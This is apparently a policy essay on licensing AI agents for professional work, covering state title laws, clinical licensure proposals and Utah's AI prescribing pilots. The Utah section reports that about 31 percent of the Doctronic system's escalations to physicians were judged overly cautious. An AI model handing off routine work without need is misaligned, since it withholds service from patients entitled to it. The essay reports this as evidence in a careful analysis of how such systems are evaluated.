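Laws on titles are narrower still. Under an early Oregon rule, in effect since January 2026, a nonhuman entity, including an AI agent, "may not use" certain nursing titles (Oregon Legislature, 2025). As under California's title law, an agent can comply by changing its name. The Washington State Legislature's *House Bill 2155* (2026) also covers the work itself, making it unlawful to practice nursing "unless that human person has been licensed".

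The Delaware General Assembly's *House Bill No. 191* (2026) reserves titles and also provides that a nonhuman entity "may not be licensed" as a nurse or physician assistant, or certified to practice medicine. Cape Gazette's *Healthcare AI bill passes unanimously in the House* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor, Cindy Romer, said it "does not ban AI in healthcare". That is true of AI that assists a doctor, but Delaware has ruled out occupational licenses for agents that replace one. A future legislature that wanted such agents would need another instrument, perhaps a temporary agreement like Utah's.

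### What the permit covers when the model changes

Once a government has decided which work needs a permit, it has to decide what the permit covers: the model, the agent built on it, the deployer (whichever agent it uses), or a single deployment at one site.

The difference shows when something changes. Developers update models often, and a business can replace one company's model with another's in an afternoon.

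| The permit covers | The developer updates the model | The business swaps in another model |
|---|---|---|
| The model | One new test serves every agent built on it | Any other permitted model will do |
| The agent | The maker of each agent must test again | The result is a new agent and needs a new permit |
| The deployer | Nothing happens, unless the permit requires notice | Nothing happens, unless the permit requires notice |
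| One deployment | Every site must test again | Every site needs a new permit |

Suppose 200 agents run on one model, each at 50 sites, and the developer updates the model six times a year. Retesting after every update would take six tests a year if the permit covers the model, 1,200 if each agent needs its own permit, and 60,000 if each deployment does. If each test has 3,000 cases and a physician spends five minutes grading each one, a test takes 250 hours. Unless regulators can automate most of the grading, only a permit for the model would keep physicians' workload low.

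Regulators would learn the least about the work from a permit for the bare model, because testing the model alone cannot show whether a deployer has connected it to a bank account or told it to keep clients talking. They would learn the most by issuing a permit for each deployment. Anthropic's vending machine did well in one office and badly in another with the same setup, and permits for self-driving cars often limit where the cars may go. But few small businesses could afford a separate test at every site.

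If the deployer holds the permit, the duty falls on a business that clients can find, and that business can choose its own tools. But clients may end up using a different agent from the one the regulator tested. A clinic could pass with the best model on the market and switch to a cheaper one the next day.

European law deals with part of this problem by moving the provider's duties to whoever makes the change. Under the draft guidelines, a business may take on those duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose. If the home-care company buys an agent to handle its invoices and then uses it to rank applicants, the company can become a provider.

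An agent that keeps a memory of past work may behave differently in June than it did in January, even if nobody has updated it. Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently meet the Act's requirements. If that is right, a permit has to require periodic retesting as well as retesting after updates.

A workable compromise is to issue the permit to the deployer for a named agent running on a named version of a model. A new version would need a fresh test before it served clients. The deployer should be able to release an urgent fix at once, notify the authority, and have the fix tested afterward. Otherwise, an agent with a known dangerous error would stay in use until the new version was tested. For small deployers, the agent's maker could run the test once and share the result, and each deployer would only have to show that its own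 setup matched the one tested.

### Which government issues it

In the United States, states are the natural issuers of these permits because they license the professions. But an agent on the internet can serve clients in all 50 states on its first day, and testing the same software 50 times would cost more while revealing very little more. Multistate nursing licenses suggest a partial solution. Washington's law recognizes them, so a nurse who qualifies in another state can work in Washington without qualifying again. Similarly, one state could test an agent and the others could accept the result. The risk is that developers would all apply to the most lenient state.

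*From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how successive British governments told existing regulators to govern AI at the point of use, each in its own field. In 2021 the government recognized the drawbacks of this approach, including contradictory rules across sectors and overlapping mandates. By then, four regulators had set up a forum to coordinate their digital work. Regulators would need to coordinate on the home-care agent too, because one morning of its work could involve those for health, employment, finance and advertising.

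A single national permit would avoid much of this, but a national government can also preempt state rules, overriding them with federal law, without putting a permit in their place. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year moratorium on most state regulation of AI, but in July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium. Engadget's *Illinois is the first state to ban AI therapists* suggested soon afterward that the Illinois law might test the Trump administration's opposition to state rules. In December 2025 an executive order from President Trump created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws.

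An executive order cannot cancel a state statute by itself. That takes an act of Congress, or a court ruling that the statute conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. As of early December 2026, no known federal statute overrides the states' therapy and title laws. The five states on Becker's list all passed their laws after the order.

A state that worries about preemption has a reason to rely on its ordinary licensing acts, because a law that names AI is easier to preempt. The House moratorium would have exempted many laws that treat AI and other technology alike. A rule that only licensed people may practice medicine applies to everyone, and California's regulator interprets it as already covering AI.

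### When the service changes its name

Companies typically get around a sector rule by relabeling the service. Suppose a company sells an app that provides AI therapy for panic attacks, and its home state then forbids that service. The company renames the product "wellness coaching" and adds a notice that it is no substitute for clinical care, but does not change the software.

Colorado's law exempts coaching, journaling, mood monitoring, safety planning and "other wellness tools", provided that they carry such a notice and "do not diagnose or treat mental health disorders". Any company can add the notice, so the exemption depends on whether the app really treats a condition such as panic disorder. Illinois and Nevada exempt self-help products that do not "purport" to offer professional care, which comes closer to letting the company decide whether its product is exempt. Few people want the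 state to license a diary, which is a decent reason for such exemptions, but some of these products reply to the user, as a diary does not.

In legal work, the preferred label is "information", and it can stay the same even when an agent does more than inform. An agent that tells tenants how much notice a landlord must give is providing information. If it tells one tenant to withhold the rent, it is giving advice, and if it then writes to the landlord, it is acting for the tenant.

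A regulator can detect relabeling without seeing the software. The simplest method is to send the product the same messages before and after the name changes. If a user who reports a diagnosis of panic disorder gets the same week of exercises from the "coach" as from the "therapist", only the name has changed. Inspectors posing as clients can do this cheaply and score each reply against the verbs in the statute. The regulator can also compare the disclaimer with the company's advertisements, the search terms it pays for and its pitches to employers and insurers. The Commission's draft has the right rule for this comparison, under which all of a provider's materials count and an isolated disclaimer carries little weight. A sample of real conversations, with names removed, would show what clients use the product for.

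These methods work less well on general-purpose agents, which have no label to change. Many of them would also give the panicked user a week of exercises. A regulator who treated that as unlicensed therapy would have to cut off many people who have nobody else to ask. Nevada's wording avoids this by covering only systems programmed to provide therapy. But under that wording, a developer who builds and carefully tests a system for panic disorder breaks the law, while a developer who sells a general agent and never mentions panic disorder does not.

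## Setting the entry test, the supervised period and the scope of work

The two most detailed proposals for how an AI agent could earn a permit are for American medicine, and both borrow the stages a clinician goes through to get a license.

### A clinician's license applied to AI

*Software as a Medical Practitioner* (Bressman, Shachar, Stern and Mehrotra, 2025) starts from the problem that the FDA's device rules fit generative AI badly. The agency has cleared more than 1,000 AI tools under those rules, mostly for narrow tasks such as classifying lesions on a lung scan. *From Software to Practitioner* (Dattani, 2025) summarizes three reasons for the poor fit. Developers keep updating their models, while the rules assume a single review of a fixed product. Nobody can list in advance every use of a model that reads scans, doses drugs and counsels patients. And if one company builds the model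 and others adapt and extend it, the regulator may not know which of them is accountable.

Bressman and colleagues would license AI systems much as states license nurse practitioners and physician assistants, who see patients under varying degrees of supervision. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, reproduces their stage-by-stage comparison. An AI system would first take "AI national board examinations", technical tests of competencies the authority has defined beforehand. It would then enter a "residency", a supervised pilot at an accredited health system.

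The license would list which functions the system may perform, for which patients and with how much independence. Each hospital could allow fewer functions, or switch the system off if its local results were poor. Every year the system would take updated tests, and a board would review its clinical results. The board would also handle complaints and keep a public database of disciplined models. It could put a system on probation, order changes, or suspend or revoke the license.

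The comparison with clinicians is weakest on what is licensed. According to *FDA approval for AI isn't working. What about medical licenses instead?* (Trang, 2025), the developer would get a license for the base model. A nurse practitioner who changes hospitals keeps the same training and habits, but a base model's behavior depends on how each deployer sets it up. The hospital's own check therefore matters more for AI than for people.

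### An agent in a rural clinic

*A Licensure Framework for Autonomous Clinical AI* (2026), by Alon Bergman, Robert Wachter and Ezekiel Emanuel, covers agents that make care decisions without a clinician reviewing each case. Bergman told Penn LDI that AI assistance for existing clinicians cannot close a shortfall of tens of thousands of physicians, because the number of clinicians to assist is limited. Only agents that handle some care on their own would add capacity.

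Bergman's example is an agent providing primary care at a rural, federally supported health center that has lost most or all of its physicians.

| Stage | What the agent must do | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examination | Match or beat the median recent human test-taker on all three steps of the US Medical Licensing Examination, and pass any relevant specialty exam at the same level | Sit the tests | See patients |
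| Supervised period | Perform adequately with a set number of patients | See patients at the clinic while human clinicians review its cases | Work without that review |
| License | Stay within a defined scope and hand serious cases to a human | Take histories, recommend next steps and perhaps settle routine cases | Prescribe without a clinician |
| Renewal, every one or two years | Keep performing well under continuous monitoring | Go on working within its scope | Rely on an expired license |

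Suppose a patient has had a cough for two weeks and would otherwise wait a month for an appointment. The licensed agent takes a full history online. It can tell the patient what to watch for if the cough looks harmless, and it passes the case to a human if the patient is losing weight. But if the patient needs an antibiotic, a clinician still has to prescribe it, and at this clinic that clinician may be hundreds of miles away. The first license would therefore relieve less of the shortage than Bergman's argument suggests, until the authority widened the license's scope.

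The supervised period has a similar problem, because somebody has to review the cases. By the rule of thumb used earlier for prescription refills, 3,000 cases without a dangerous mistake would put the upper bound on the true rate of such mistakes at about one in 1,000. A clinic with 20 visits a day would need 150 working days to collect that many cases. At five minutes a case, the review would take 250 hours of clinicians' time, and the clinic has hardly any clinicians. One dangerous mistake in the 3,000 cases would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 1,000, and the agent would need roughly 4,700 cases in total, with no further mistakes, to bring it back down to one in 1,000.

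Bressman and colleagues would hold the residency at health systems that already have expertise in AI. Those systems have more reviewers, but their patients may differ from the rural clinic's. Bergman calls local validation "nonnegotiable" because a vendor's good results may not carry over to a hospital's own patients. Bergman's example is the Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital warning system for a life-threatening reaction to infection. A sensible compromise would be to collect most of the cases at a large center and then require a shorter trial at each new clinic, with clinicians reviewing the cases remotely.

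### What an examination score predicts

An early version of ChatGPT passed the US medical licensing exam in 2023, according to DHInsights' *FDA floats "board exam" model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026). Models are much better now, so requiring an agent to match the median human score would probably exclude few of the leading ones. The requirement is useful only if agents that score well also work safely with patients.

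Andrew Bean and colleagues tested this in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (2025). They gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios from a set of ten and asked them what the condition might be and what to do, such as call an ambulance or stay at home. Some participants, chosen at random, could consult one of three AI models, while the others used whatever source they liked.

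| | Models working alone | People using the same models |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9 percent of cases | Under 34.5 percent |
| Chose the right course of action | 56.3 percent of cases | Under 44.2 percent |

Bean and colleagues found that people with a model did no better than people without one. Some left out important details, and some didn't act on a correct suggestion. The researchers also had AI models play the patients, but these simulated conversations did not predict the failures. This is a good reason for a regulator not to rely on simulated patients, even though they cost so little.

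The three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, are now far behind the best models. The participants weren't ill, and they had to lead the conversation themselves, whereas an agent built to run a medical visit would ask about the missing details. The 34.5 percent figure is therefore a poor forecast for the rural agent, but the gap in the table still shows that a model's score when tested alone can be a poor guide to how its conversations with patients turn out.

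Doctors can also fail to benefit from a model that does well alone. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 physicians to diagnose written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76 percent with the model and 74 percent without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 percent.

In an August 2026 paper described by Southwick (2026) in *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Emanuel and several co-authors use results of this kind to argue that human oversight "will likely worsen patient care" once AI is better than doctors at a task, because doctors who overrule it will introduce more errors than they fix. If they are right, reviewers in the supervised period of Emanuel's own licensing proposal could mark an agent down for being correct. The authority could reduce this risk by having several clinicians judge each decision without knowing who made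 it, and by checking what happened to the patient.

The cardiologist Eric Topol objected that the paper's claim "remains unproven" because the studies behind it did not involve real-world medicine. Emanuel concedes that only a few of them took place in real clinical settings. Two of the paper's authors also have money at stake. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and Neal Khosla runs a virtual primary care company.

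One of the larger studies in working clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), is more encouraging about AI. Korom and colleagues compared 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians who had an AI tool checking their work made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than clinicians who did not. OpenAI and the company that owns the clinics ran the study together. The results support using AI to check clinicians' work, but provide little evidence about an agent that sees patients alone.

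An agent that works alone must also recognize when to stop. According to STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now*, a January 2026 opinion article, AI does much worse at asking for help or admitting uncertainty than at medical exams. An overall score can hide this weakness. Suppose two agents each handle 1,000 visits, ten of which are emergencies. The first is right 97 percent of the time, and its 30 mistakes are all minor. The second is right 99 percent of the time, but five of its ten mistakes are missed emergencies, each of which could kill a patient. A test that counts every error equally ranks the second agent higher.

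Liam McCoy, a neurology resident and AI ethicist at the University of Alberta, objects to reusing exams written for people. In a Medscape article that appears as Awesome Capital's *Should The FDA Require "Clinical Licensure" of AI Tools For Doctors?* (2026), he points out that a model can excel at one test and fail badly at another. Examiners can't assume that a model that knows the treatment for a rare heart defect also knows when to call an ambulance, as they can with a doctor.

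The exam is still worth keeping as a cheap way to reject bad agents before they work with patients. It should include cases where the right answer is to refer the patient to someone else, and an agent that misses any emergency should fail, whatever its total score. But the permit should depend mainly on the supervised period.

### How good is good enough

Even a good test needs a pass mark. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, asked whether 95, 80 or 70 percent accuracy is good enough for a system that detects sepsis. "We don't know the answer to these questions," he said (Tanner, 2026, *States split on regulating AI in medicine*).

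The FDA raised the same question in an August 2026 discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), the agency suggests comparing a device either with the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or with "a median clinician in practice." The panel is the stricter standard because it can catch mistakes a typical doctor would make.

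Comparing an agent with a typical doctor requires data on how often doctors misdiagnose patients, and Emanuel says nobody has a good estimate of that. The authority would therefore have to score human clinicians on the same cases as the agent. This would roughly double the work but would give the pass mark some basis in fact.

The fairest comparison also depends on where the agent will work. A patient at the rural clinic may have to choose between the agent and a month's wait, so an agent slightly worse than the median doctor could still improve care there. The same agent could worsen care in a city with plenty of doctors. This is a good reason to license an agent for a particular setting, as Bergman proposes.

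According to DHInsights, the FDA's paper goes beyond the pass mark and describes a possible "board exam" in five areas: clinical knowledge, analytic ability, safety behaviors, communication, and performance across different populations. Tests in real settings would follow and could include a shadow deployment, in which the system handles live cases without affecting anyone's care. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the FDA would test the finished product as patients or clinicians will use it, and not the base model alone. That avoids the weakness of Bressman and colleagues' license for the base model.

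The paper suggests a grid for the scope of work. One axis runs from giving information to acting autonomously, and the other measures how much harm a wrong output could do. A regulator could use it to let the rural agent explain a blood test on its own while requiring a clinician for a change in insulin dose. But *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Covington, points out that the FDA does not say how much evidence each part of the grid would require.

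None of this is policy yet. The FDA describes the paper as neither draft nor final guidance, and took comments on it until October 19. Covington expects that formal policy could take months or years.

### Who would run the tests

Rittenberg, Perlis and Inouye (2025) responded to Bressman and colleagues' article in an accompanying editorial, *Applying Clinical Licensure Principles to Artificial Intelligence*. They call the proposal "a clever thought experiment", but they expect that a central regulator would still have to examine each model's potential for harm before anyone uses it. They also question who would answer for a model's errors and whether a licensing body for AI could acquire the expertise that medical boards have about doctors.

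The proposal partly answers the first objection, because the FDA could keep its role in reviewing systems before they reach patients. Bressman told Medscape that the plan still has "a lot of details to figure out". Bressman thinks the most important change would be stronger oversight after release, which is "not the strength of the FDA." This weakness is also a problem for the FDA's own suggestion that it might accept more uncertainty before approval in return for closer monitoring afterward.

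The objection about expertise is harder to answer. Bressman and colleagues would prefer a new federal board for AI, but they also suggest that state medical boards could handle discipline. Those boards can recognize bad medical care, but they have little experience with software, and their members would be judging a competitor.

Bergman's team proposes that Congress create an Office of Clinical AI Oversight within the Department of Health and Human Services. The office would certify autonomous clinical agents against a performance standard, and fees from developers would pay for it. It would set the standard by drawing on the bodies that accredit residency programs and hospitals and the boards that certify specialists. It would also depend on the owners of the licensing exam for scores, because since 2022 they have told candidates only whether they passed the exam's first step.

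Federal certification would bind the states, so developers would not have to prove an agent's competence 50 times. The states would still control scope of practice and supervision, which could cause conflict. For example, a state could accept the federal certificate but allow the agent only to take patient histories.

### The bill in Congress and the push for one license

The *Healthy Technology Act of 2025*, which Representative David Schweikert of Arizona introduced in January 2025, would let AI prescribe drugs under federal law. It would count an AI system as a "practitioner" if both the state involved authorizes it to prescribe and the FDA has approved, cleared or otherwise authorized it. The bill leaves the entry exam, the supervised period and the scope of work to the FDA and the state.

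The bill is unlikely to pass. LegisLetter's *H.R. 238* listed no cosponsors as of April 2026, and PolicySoup's *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* shows the bill still in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. It will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless Congress passes it first. Schweikert introduced a similar bill in 2023, according to the Office of Rep. David Schweikert's *Your LMM Pharmacy* (2025). That bill also lapsed.

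AI health companies are also lobbying federal officials for a single national license, according to GRIP's *AI firms push national licensing system amid clinical liability questions*. They complain that state-by-state approval slows innovation. No such license is known to exist as of early December 2026. Bergman also wants a national system, but only with a real federal standard. Without one, companies would get access to every state while patients would lose their current protections.

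Some advocates are trying the states instead. Nonalgorithmic's *Who answers when the machine holds the license?* (2026) describes a model law from the Cicero Institute, a policy group founded by Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. A company would first get a two-year provisional license, then a full license once its AI performed at least as well as "a reasonably prudent human healthcare provider." If the state failed to decide on the provisional license within 90 days, the company would receive it automatically, based on its own sworn statement.

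That deadline would undermine the entry test. Testing an agent on 3,000 supervised cases would take the rural clinic seven months, so a careful regulator would miss the deadline and a company could start work without passing the test. A deadline is reasonable, since a slow agency can keep a useful service from patients, but the penalty for missing it should be different, such as a refund of the company's fee. Idaho and Iowa legislators introduced earlier versions of the law in 2026, but neither bill passed.

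The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest US doctors' group, accepts a narrower kind of license. In its October 2026 framework, as quoted by Nonalgorithmic, it defines licensure as "authorization for an AI system to operate in a defined clinical capacity" and states that this is not a license to practice medicine. It opposes anything broader, and in November it published an article titled "Who can be licensed as a physician? Not AI". The rural agent's license, with its short list of permitted tasks, could arguably satisfy the AMA's definition, but the AMA would presumably still object to the agent working without a physician.

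### Law, accounting and teaching

An exam, a written scope of work, an expiry date and regular retesting could work in any occupation, because they need only an authority with the power to grant and withdraw permits. The supervised period and the local checks are harder to transfer, because most other occupations have only some of what medicine already has: accredited residency programs, hospitals that decide which procedures each doctor may perform, and a national data bank of disciplinary actions.

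Law has a demanding exam but generally no residency. Whether a model passes a rule based on the median can also depend on the comparison group. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's Bar Exam Performance* (2024), Eric Martínez estimated that GPT-4 scored at about the 62nd percentile of first-time takers, but only at about the 48th percentile of those who passed. Bergman's rule would admit the model under the first comparison and reject it under the second.

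Law school clinics, where students already represent clients under a lawyer's supervision, could host a residency for legal agents. Judging an agent by its results would be difficult, since a good lawyer can lose a weak case. An authority could more easily check specific parts of the work, such as whether the agent met every deadline and cited real court decisions. Many lawyers also practice alone, so they have no colleagues who could do what a hospital's committee does.

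Accounting is probably the easiest of the three. An examiner can plant 50 errors in a company's books from a past year and count how many an agent finds, with no risk to any client. The supervised period could therefore be short. A federal board already inspects the accounting firms that audit public companies, and it could inspect their agents too. Ordinary bookkeeping usually needs no permit.

Teaching already has exams and a period of supervised student teaching, and a school district could play the hospital's role by deciding which classes may use an agent. But the results of teaching take longer to appear. A child who learns fractions badly in September may not show it until spring, and by then the developer may have replaced the agent's model several times. An exam can test whether an agent knows fractions, but not whether it would notice a child who has stopped eating lunch. A first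 permit for teaching should therefore cover only tutoring in a single subject, with a human teacher still responsible for the class.

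## How Utah permits AI systems to prescribe

Utah has let companies test AI prescribing on real patients since January 2026, while the licensing proposals for clinical AI have not been implemented. Utah's agreements with these companies are the closest working example of a permit system for AI agents, though each covers a narrow task for a limited time.

### A promise not to enforce

In the agreement that the Utah Office of AI Policy signed with Doctronic, the Division of Professional Licensing promises to "forgo any enforcement action" for unlicensed practice when Doctronic's system renews a prescription, though Utah did not change its law to let software practice medicine. The division makes a similar promise to the physicians whose names go on the renewals, who might otherwise face discipline for unprofessional conduct if they had never spoken to the patient.

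The promise holds only while Doctronic keeps to the agreement. If the system renewed a drug that wasn't on its list, the division could treat the renewal as unlicensed practice. The promise also binds only the division, so injured patients can still sue and federal agencies can still enforce their own rules.

To negotiate an agreement, a company tells the office which rule stands in its way and submits a safety plan. Outside clinicians review the plan, and the company usually revises it several times. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, the company also provides a demonstration version of its system that the office can test and try to make misbehave. The office and the agency that regulates the field then decide whether to sign.

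None of these steps resembles the licensing exam in Bergman's proposal. Doctronic's application cited a study of 500 urgent-care visits, in which the system's top diagnosis matched the clinician's in 81 percent of cases and its treatment plan matched in 99.2 percent. Doctronic's two founders were among the study's authors. The study also tested the system on new complaints, which is a different task from renewing old prescriptions.

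### A renewal from start to finish

Suppose a woman has taken the blood pressure drug lisinopril for years and has no refills left. She opens a free Doctronic account, proves her identity through an outside service, and uploads a photo of her pill bottle. The system checks that the name on the label is hers. It then looks her up in Surescripts, a network with records of patients' prescriptions, to see whether a doctor has changed her dose since that bottle was filled.

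Next, the system asks about side effects, allergies, other drugs, new illnesses and recent lab tests. If her answers fit the guidelines, it recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days. If they conflict or suggest a complication, it passes the case to a physician. It can't change her dose or start her on another drug, and she can ask for a physician at any point.

The list of drugs the system may renew has about 190 entries, including asthma inhalers, antidepressants, birth control pills and blood thinners. It excludes controlled substances and injectable drugs.

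Doctronic's safety plan, which became part of the agreement, divides the pilot into three phases. In phase one, a physician licensed in Utah reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In the signed agreement, this phase covered the first 250 patients in total, whatever drugs they took. The Utah Office of AI Policy says the state has since changed the rule, and each group of drugs must now reach 250 prescriptions separately. The drug list has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health. If the groups match those classes, phase one now requires at least 2,250 prescriptions. The change is an improvement because 250 renewals of allergy pills without problems are little evidence that the system can safely renew blood thinners.

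In phase two, the system sends renewals for the next 1,000 patients straight to the pharmacy, and physicians review every one afterward. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check only 10 percent of cases in this phase, but under the agreement, sampling begins in phase three, when physicians review 5 to 10 percent of renewals each month.

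Fierce Healthcare found that the pilot was still in phase one seven months after it began, with physicians approving every renewal. As of early December 2026, no group of drugs is known to have moved to phase two. Some news coverage has made the system sound more independent than it was. In July, *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026) described Utah as the first state to let a chatbot renew prescriptions without a doctor.

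### The first five months

In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The table applies the published percentages to 1,000 imaginary requests.

| What happened | Published share | Requests out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| The system recommended renewal | 72 percent of requests | 720 |
| The first physician agreed | 91 percent of recommendations | 655 |
| The first or a second physician agreed | 97 percent of recommendations | 698 |
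| The system escalated the case to a physician | 28 percent of requests | 280 |
| The physician found the escalation appropriate | 69 percent of escalations | 193 |
| The physician found it overly cautious | 31 percent of escalations | 87 |

When the first physician did not approve a renewal, it was because they wanted more information, such as a lab result. A second physician then reviewed the case and usually thought the renewal was fine as it stood. About 22 of the 720 recommendations had neither physician's support.

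Doctronic's own physicians did the reviewing, so the company was evaluating its own system. The 97 percent figure is also biased upward, because the second physician saw only cases in which the first had objected and could therefore raise the figure but not lower it. A fairer check would also give the second physician a random sample of the renewals that the first had approved, without revealing the first physician's answer.

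A more serious problem is that the physicians judged each renewal on the information the system had gathered. If the system didn't ask about a patient's kidneys, the physician might also lack that information and could agree with a wrong decision. According to the Utah Medical Board, its chair, Alan Smith, raised a version of this problem at the board's May meeting. He warned that the system's interpretation depends on what patients tell it, and that they may leave out part of their medical history.

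The state has been fairly open about the limits of its evidence. About three months into the pilot, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. It also included Doctronic's analysis, which rated the disagreements between the system and physicians as minor-to-moderate risk at worst. But a physician had approved every prescription, so the lack of serious incidents is weak evidence of how safely the system would work alone. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system also found potential vulnerabilities, though the office thought its safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely. The office had only anecdotal evidence of benefits so far, such as round-the-clock service and help in several languages.

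An independent review has begun. The slides that the office showed the medical board, State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, list an outside evaluation as "initiated", and *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the state announced outside evaluators in October. As of early December, no findings are known to be public, so the 91 and 97 percent figures still rest on the judgment of Doctronic's physicians.

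Even if the figures are right, they describe a system that may soon change. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals, since so many escalations were overly cautious. The state says it is in no hurry. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar who now sits on the state's advisory group for health care AI, has warned that companies may alter a system after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. That risk applies here because Doctronic's safety plan provides for regular updates but has no step for retesting an updated system.

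### Legion, Nolla and the newer pilots

Utah has set clearer standards in its later agreements. Doctronic's agreement names the measurements the company must report, including how often physicians agree with the system, but sets no number the system must reach. Legion Health's agreement, which covers antidepressants and other maintenance psychiatric drugs, sets one.

| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
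|---|---|---|---|
| What the system may do | Renew about 190 common drugs | Renew certain psychiatric drugs | Diagnose mild acne and prescribe treatments for the skin |
| Review before prescriptions go out | One physician | One physician | Two independent physicians |
| Agreement needed to advance | No number in the agreement | Over 98 percent on the first 250 requests | At least 95 percent, with no missed "hard stop" |
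| Next stage | Physicians review all renewals afterward for 1,000 patients | Physicians review 1,000 requests afterward and must agree on over 99 percent | Physicians review prescriptions weekly |

A hard stop is a condition that forces the system to hand the patient to a human. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, Legion's hard stops include suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects and pregnancy. Its system is not allowed to renew benzodiazepines or antipsychotics.

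Nolla's agreement went further than the earlier ones because its system can start a treatment. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reported the approval on October 5 and gave a starting price of $4.99 a month. The system may prescribe only mild topical treatments, such as tretinoin and azelaic acid. It must turn away minors, patients who are pregnant or breastfeeding, and anyone with severe acne. Nolla must report a severe adverse event within 24 hours, and every prescription then goes back to physician review.

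Nolla was one of three pilots announced that week. August AI may renew existing prescriptions on terms broadly like Doctronic's, with a physician reviewing every renewal at first. Expect Fitness may offer symptom screening and conservative physical therapy exercises. The new systems could eventually provide care plans and medications without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*). Two of the state's main health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on (Bruce, 2026, *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*).

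The office has also made agreements outside prescribing. National Law Review names two other participants, ElizaChat and Dentacor. Most of the agreements still involve clinical work, which the office attributes to how heavily the state regulates that work.

### What a pass would prove

Legion's first threshold requires more than 98 percent agreement, which allows at most four disagreements in 250 requests, since five would make agreement exactly 98 percent. Whether a system passes depends partly on luck. If physicians would agree with a system 97 percent of the time in the long run, it would average 7.5 disagreements per 250 requests, but some batches would have four or fewer and pass.

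If p is the true rate of agreement and the requests are independent, the chance of passing is the sum, for k = 0 to 4, of C(250, k) × (1 − p)^k × p^(250 − k), where k is the number of disagreements and C(250, k) is the number of ways to pick which k requests they fall on. The second mark allows at most nine disagreements in 1,000 requests, so the same formula applies with k running from 0 to 9 and 1,000 in place of 250.

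| True rate of agreement | Chance of passing the first 250 | Chance of passing the next 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 97 percent | 13 percent | Under 0.001 percent |
| 98 percent | 44 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 99 percent | 89 percent | 46 percent |
| 99.5 percent | 99 percent | 97 percent |

About one in eight systems that fall a full percentage point short of the standard would pass the first test. The second test catches nearly all of them, but only after patients have received their medication. A system with a true rate of 97 percent would send out about 30 disputed renewals among the 1,000 in the second test, unless the monthly reports led the state to stop it sooner. A larger first test would catch more weak systems before they send out renewals without review.

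Doctronic's published results would not meet Legion's first threshold. At 91 percent agreement, 250 recommendations would include 22 or 23 disagreements, and at the higher figure of 97 percent they would include seven or eight. This makes the lack of a numerical threshold in Doctronic's agreement with Utah harder to defend, though it does not prove that Doctronic's system is worse, because Legion's short list of drugs may be easier to get right.

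The office told the medical board that physicians agree with Doctronic's system about as often as they agree with each other. If two physicians reviewing the same case agree only about 91 percent of the time, a system will rarely reach the 98 percent mark when physicians judge independently. A company that reports such a score may have very simple cases, or its reviewers may be approving whatever they see. The state could find out which by adding deliberately wrong recommendations to the queue and counting how many the reviewers catch.

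Agreement also doesn't establish safety. Suppose Legion completes both stages, 1,250 requests in all, without seriously harming anyone. By the 3/n rule, the state could be 95 percent confident that the true rate of serious harm is below 3/1,250, or 0.24 percent. At 100,000 renewals a year, that would still allow up to 240 serious harms annually. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 requests without a serious harm.

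The bound is even weaker for small groups of patients. If only 60 of the 1,250 took a particular drug, the bound for that drug is about 5 percent. The bound also holds only if somebody notices every harm, and slow kidney damage may not appear until long after a 90-day renewal.

Nolla's rule against missed hard stops targets danger more directly, but it has the same weakness. If only ten patients in its first stage should trigger a hard stop and the system catches all ten, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26 percent. The state should test hard stops separately, with hundreds of simulated patients who are pregnant, underage or otherwise ineligible. Simulated patients are a poor way to reproduce real conversations, but they are good enough to check whether a system obeys a fixed rule.

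### The medical board's objection

Doctronic promised in its safety plan to share its benchmark results with the Utah Medical Licensing Board, but the board learned of the agreement only after the system was live. On April 20, 2026, the board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, pending further discussion.

The Utah Department of Commerce refused the next day. It argued mainly that a physician still reviewed every refill, so patients were already getting the normal standard of care. It also rejected the board's suggestion that financial motives had overridden safety, and complained that the board should have written its letter in a public meeting. The board ratified the letter unanimously at its public meeting on May 21. Both of its public members attended and explained why they had not signed in April.

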